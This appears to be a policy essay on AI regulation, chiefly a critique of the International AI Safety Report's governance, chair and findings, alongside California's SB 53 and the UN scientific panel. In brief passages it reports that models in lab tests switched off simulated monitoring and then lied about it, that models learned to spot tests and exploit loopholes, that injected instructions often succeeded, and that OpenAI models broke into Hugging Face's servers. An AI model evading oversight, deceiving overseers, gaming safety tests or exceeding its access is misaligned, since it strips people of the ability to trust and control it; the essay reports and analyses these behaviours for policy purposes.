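In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. Lawmakers could reduce the danger to competition by applying the new duties only to developers above the existing $500 million threshold.

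State lawmakers introduced more AI bills in December, including proposals for independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The act already requires the state's technology department to recommend changes to the act's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. The recommendations cover which models and companies are subject to the law, but not which incidents companies must report. New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws have the same gap.

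Federal law could override all three states' laws. In December 2025, Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed a suggestion by the Federal Communications Commission that it might use its powers against state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would for three years block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would also impose federal disclosure requirements on leading models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. By early December 2026, nobody had formally introduced the draft.

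Even without such a law, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's if they are at least equivalent. These rules need not require a report to the state. A developer would have to tell the office that it was following the federal rules, but it could then report its incidents only to federal officials.

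## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the published evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. The full report is public, unlike the risk summaries that developers file in California. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing, chairs the report. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, published in February 2026, and 29 countries nominated advisers for it.

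### Origins and editions

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support a shared scientific report, and the British government commissioned Bengio to deliver it. Britain also agreed to provide the secretariat, the office that runs the project, until the participating countries find a long-term international host for it (UK government, 2025). Britain therefore still bears much of the running cost. Of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition, nine work for the UK AI Security Institute and five for Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec.

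| Publication | Date | Main subject | Countries on the advisory panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Capabilities, risks and technical safeguards | 30 |
| First full edition | January 2025 | The same, with more on open models and gaps in the evidence | 30 |
| First key update | October 2025 | New capabilities and what they mean for biology, hacking and oversight | 30 |
| Second key update | November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management | 30 |
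| Second full edition | February 2026 | "Emerging" risks from the most capable models | 29 |

Each full edition came out shortly before a summit, the first in Paris and the second in Delhi. The first edition involved 96 experts. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, before the report was published. Bengio (2025) added a note to *International AI Safety Report* saying that o3 had done well on a reasoning test he had until recently thought out of reach. He told readers to keep in mind that AI had improved since the experts assessed the risks.

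The short updates were a response to this problem. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), explained that important changes could happen within months or even weeks. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) dealt with safeguards and reported that attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input still succeeded about half the time if they had ten attempts.

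### Who writes it and who decides

The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of more than 30 people, drawn mainly from universities and research institutes. Specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to three sets of reviewers:

- the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate;
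- the senior advisers, of whom there were 24 in 2026;
- companies and civil society groups, 18 and 30 of them respectively.

The writers decide which comments to accept. The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. He must try to bring the panel to a consensus. If he fails, he decides, and panel members who still object may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

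Officials wrote these rules for the interim report and the first full edition, but in July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page still presented them as the basis of the panel's work. The 2026 edition describes the arrangement as more collective. The writing team "jointly had full discretion" under Bengio's leadership, while he kept ultimate responsibility. The two accounts are consistent as long as Bengio and the writers agree, but in a serious dispute the 2024 rules would let him overrule them.

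### Public evidence only

Like RAND's assessment for Homeland Security, the report relies on public sources. The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025 and has no classified annex. One would hardly be workable, because the panel includes nominees from China, Ukraine, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and no system of security clearances covers them all. Because the whole report is public, a government with no AI institute of its own gets the same text as Britain, and any researcher can look up a reference and dispute it.

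The writers cannot use government intelligence or companies' unpublished test results, however, which limits what they can conclude about biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues could not establish how much AI has raised the overall risk of an attack. The most direct evidence would come from trials that compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Researchers who ran such a trial on a real weapon, or published the results, might break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so they usually test people on harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues add that relevant data is "often classified", especially data on states' use of AI.

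The trials that the International AI Safety Report could cite had conflicting results. One found that models without the usual safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models. Anthropic had published the positive result, which was about its own model, and an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, had helped to pay for another trial whose results were not yet published. A government could run a more realistic trial in secret, but most readers would have to take the result on trust.

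The report also makes no policy recommendations. Each chapter on a risk instead ends with the difficulties policymakers face, such as restricting dangerous biological software without hampering medical research. Leaving out recommendations makes it easier for governments with very different policies to take part, but it also means a minister can accept every finding and do nothing without contradicting the report.

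### What the 2026 edition concluded

**Biological and chemical weapons.** By late 2025 the best models matched or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Specialised biological software is often easier to obtain. In one study of leading tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Some experts still expected the difficulty of getting equipment and materials to stop most novices.

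Criminals and groups linked to states were already using AI in cyberattacks. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used AI to automate 80 to 90% of the work of a break-in. Bengio and colleagues did not know whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. They also did not know how much it had increased the number of attacks, because incident reports rarely show whether AI was responsible. They knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, but one occurred within about five months of the report, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers.

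The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. This would require systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. According to the report, existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. But in laboratory tests models had switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it, and the length of task that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

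The International AI Safety Report's most awkward finding for governments was that models had become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes to score well. A model could therefore pass its safety tests and still have dangerous abilities that appear only after release. This also weakens the report's more reassuring findings, because many of them depend on such tests.

### How it reports disagreement

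Bengio and colleagues put disagreements in the main text and try to explain their causes. On loss of control, they write that some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributes the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. Identifying these differences is more useful than only stating that experts disagree, because new evidence could settle some of them.

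But the passage does not show how many experts hold each view. It cites six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the opposite view, and these counts do not measure expert opinion. "Some experts" could mean half the field or a handful of people. Surveys and forecasting tournaments have put numbers on such disagreements, though those numbers have their own problems. For the future of AI in general, the 2026 edition does include forecasts, along with four scenarios to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that range from stagnation to a sharp acceleration.

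### Companies and governments as reviewers

The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and OpenAI joined in 2026. They can catch technical mistakes that outsiders would miss, but they have a reason to ask for milder wording about their own products. The report names the reviewing organisations but does not publish their comments, so readers cannot see which requests the writers accepted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes its reviewers' comments with the writers' responses.

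None of the writers or senior advisers listed in the 2026 edition came from a leading AI developer. Two senior advisers to the 2025 edition moved to companies, one of them to Meta, but according to that edition they contributed before they moved. The 2024 rules also require openness about contributors' interests. The report lists contributors' affiliations at the front, which shows their employers but not any shares or consulting fees.

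Companies probably have more influence through the evidence they produce than through their comments. For example, a graph of how models perform on tests related to biological and chemical weapons uses only figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The report marks many references from AI companies with an asterisk, which helps sceptical readers, but some are unmarked, such as the reference for AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system.

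The advisory panel raises a different concern, because governments choose its members. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, updated in July 2025, Canada had sent its chief science adviser, China a professor from its Academy of Sciences, Japan a senior executive of Sony and the United States a lawyer from its Commerce Department. Members are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries, so an official on the panel may prefer findings that ministers at home will welcome.

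The main protection for the writers' independence is that the panel only advises. Bengio wrote in 2025 that it had been important to him for the British government to agree to the scientists' "complete independence". Britain still has a stake in the report, because its AI Security Institute staffs the secretariat and produces some of the research the writers cite.

### The chair's own views

Bengio campaigns on the subject he is supposed to assess neutrally. In September 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reported that he wanted guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. A week later, he told the UN Security Council that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions to the catastrophic risks they admit to (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). On 8 October, his *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier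 AI companies* (2026) called on safety-minded staff to quit and said that the world needed to slow down and that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Within days, he and Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to both full editions of the report, had joined some 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

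He also has an institutional stake. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. By his account, Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026, and it plans to raise billions more. Both countries also nominate members of his advisory panel. LawZero has no shareholders, but its funding depends partly on governments taking the danger seriously. The 2026 edition mentions research into AI that makes predictions without acting on goals of its own, and calls such systems "trustworthy by design". This is close to LawZero's aim, but the edition gives it only two sentences and covers several other approaches.

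The report's standard reply is a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any other contributor, but its content is a better defence. Although Bengio, the chair, feared catastrophe, the February 2026 report judged that existing AI could not cause a loss of control, described the evidence on biological weapons as mixed and set out the case of those who consider extinction implausible. Its senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent sceptic of such fears. Bengio's harsher statements came after the incidents of summer 2026, so he may have been responding to new evidence rather than voicing views he had earlier held back.

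If Bengio's opinions have shaped the report, they are more likely to have affected its choice of subjects than its individual sentences. The 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks from the most advanced models. Bengio attributed the change to extensive consultation and a wish not to duplicate the work of a new United Nations panel. These are sensible reasons, but the rules give him, as chair, the final say on scope. A reader who knows only the 2026 edition could also conclude that scientists now consider the omitted problems minor.

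The chair's letter of October 2026 creates a practical difficulty for the next edition, because he will need comments and unpublished details from companies whose staff he has urged to leave. Publishing the reviewers' comments and letting someone else make decisions about LawZero's field of research would address much of the concern while keeping his expertise.

### Which governments backed it

All 30 countries on the 2025 panel, including the United States and China, agreed to be named as supporters of the first edition. This is weak support, because the edition states that it does not represent the views of any government that supported its development.

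The United States withdrew from the second edition. Its nominee was still on the list in July 2025, and both key updates that autumn counted 30 countries. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) counted 29, plus the UN, the European Union and the OECD. China was among the 29 that stayed. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final one.

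Nobody has explained whether US officials objected to the content or wanted less to do with international agreements. The second reason would fit with other decisions, since the United States had refused to sign the 2025 Paris summit declaration and later opposed the general approach at the UN Security Council, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts. Under the 2024 rules, an American nominee who disliked a particular finding could have asked for a note of dissent.

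The withdrawal makes the report's findings easier for American officials to ignore, which matters because most of the leading developers are American. It did not stop publication or change the status of the findings.

### The climate panel and the UN panel

The UK government said in 2024 that the report's principles drew on practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *Publication of the International Scientific Report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted a description of the interim edition as "the closest thing we've got to an IPCC report for AI".

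The International AI Safety Report and the IPCC differ most in who controls the wording. IPCC scientists write long assessments, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, normally by consensus. A government that has accepted a sentence finds it hard to dismiss the science later. But the process is slow, and a delegation can hold out for vaguer language. Governments do not approve any of the AI report's text, so the United States could leave without delaying it, but the governments that stayed are not committed to its findings.

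The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for the UN's own panel, in which an advisory council could amend the text and approve the final report by a two-thirds majority. This would prevent a single government from blocking a sentence but allow a large enough group to rewrite it.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members from all regions, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covered seven areas, including security, human rights, the economy and culture, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that all 193 UN member states could draw on the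 report at a meeting in Geneva that month. The report's subject and audience are therefore both much broader than those of the AI Safety Report.

It can also work quickly. On 21 September it issued a brief on that summer's Hugging Face break-in without waiting for final editing. In the announcement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

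The UN panel lists almost the same three conditions as the AI Safety Report, but it defines loss of control more broadly, as any case in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face incident does not meet the AI Safety Report's stricter definition, because people did stop the models. A minister who read both documents could easily conclude that the AI Safety Report's worst case had already happened.

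Because Bengio chairs one of the two scientific bodies and co-chairs the other, a conclusion they share should give governments less confidence than one reached by two bodies with separate leaders.
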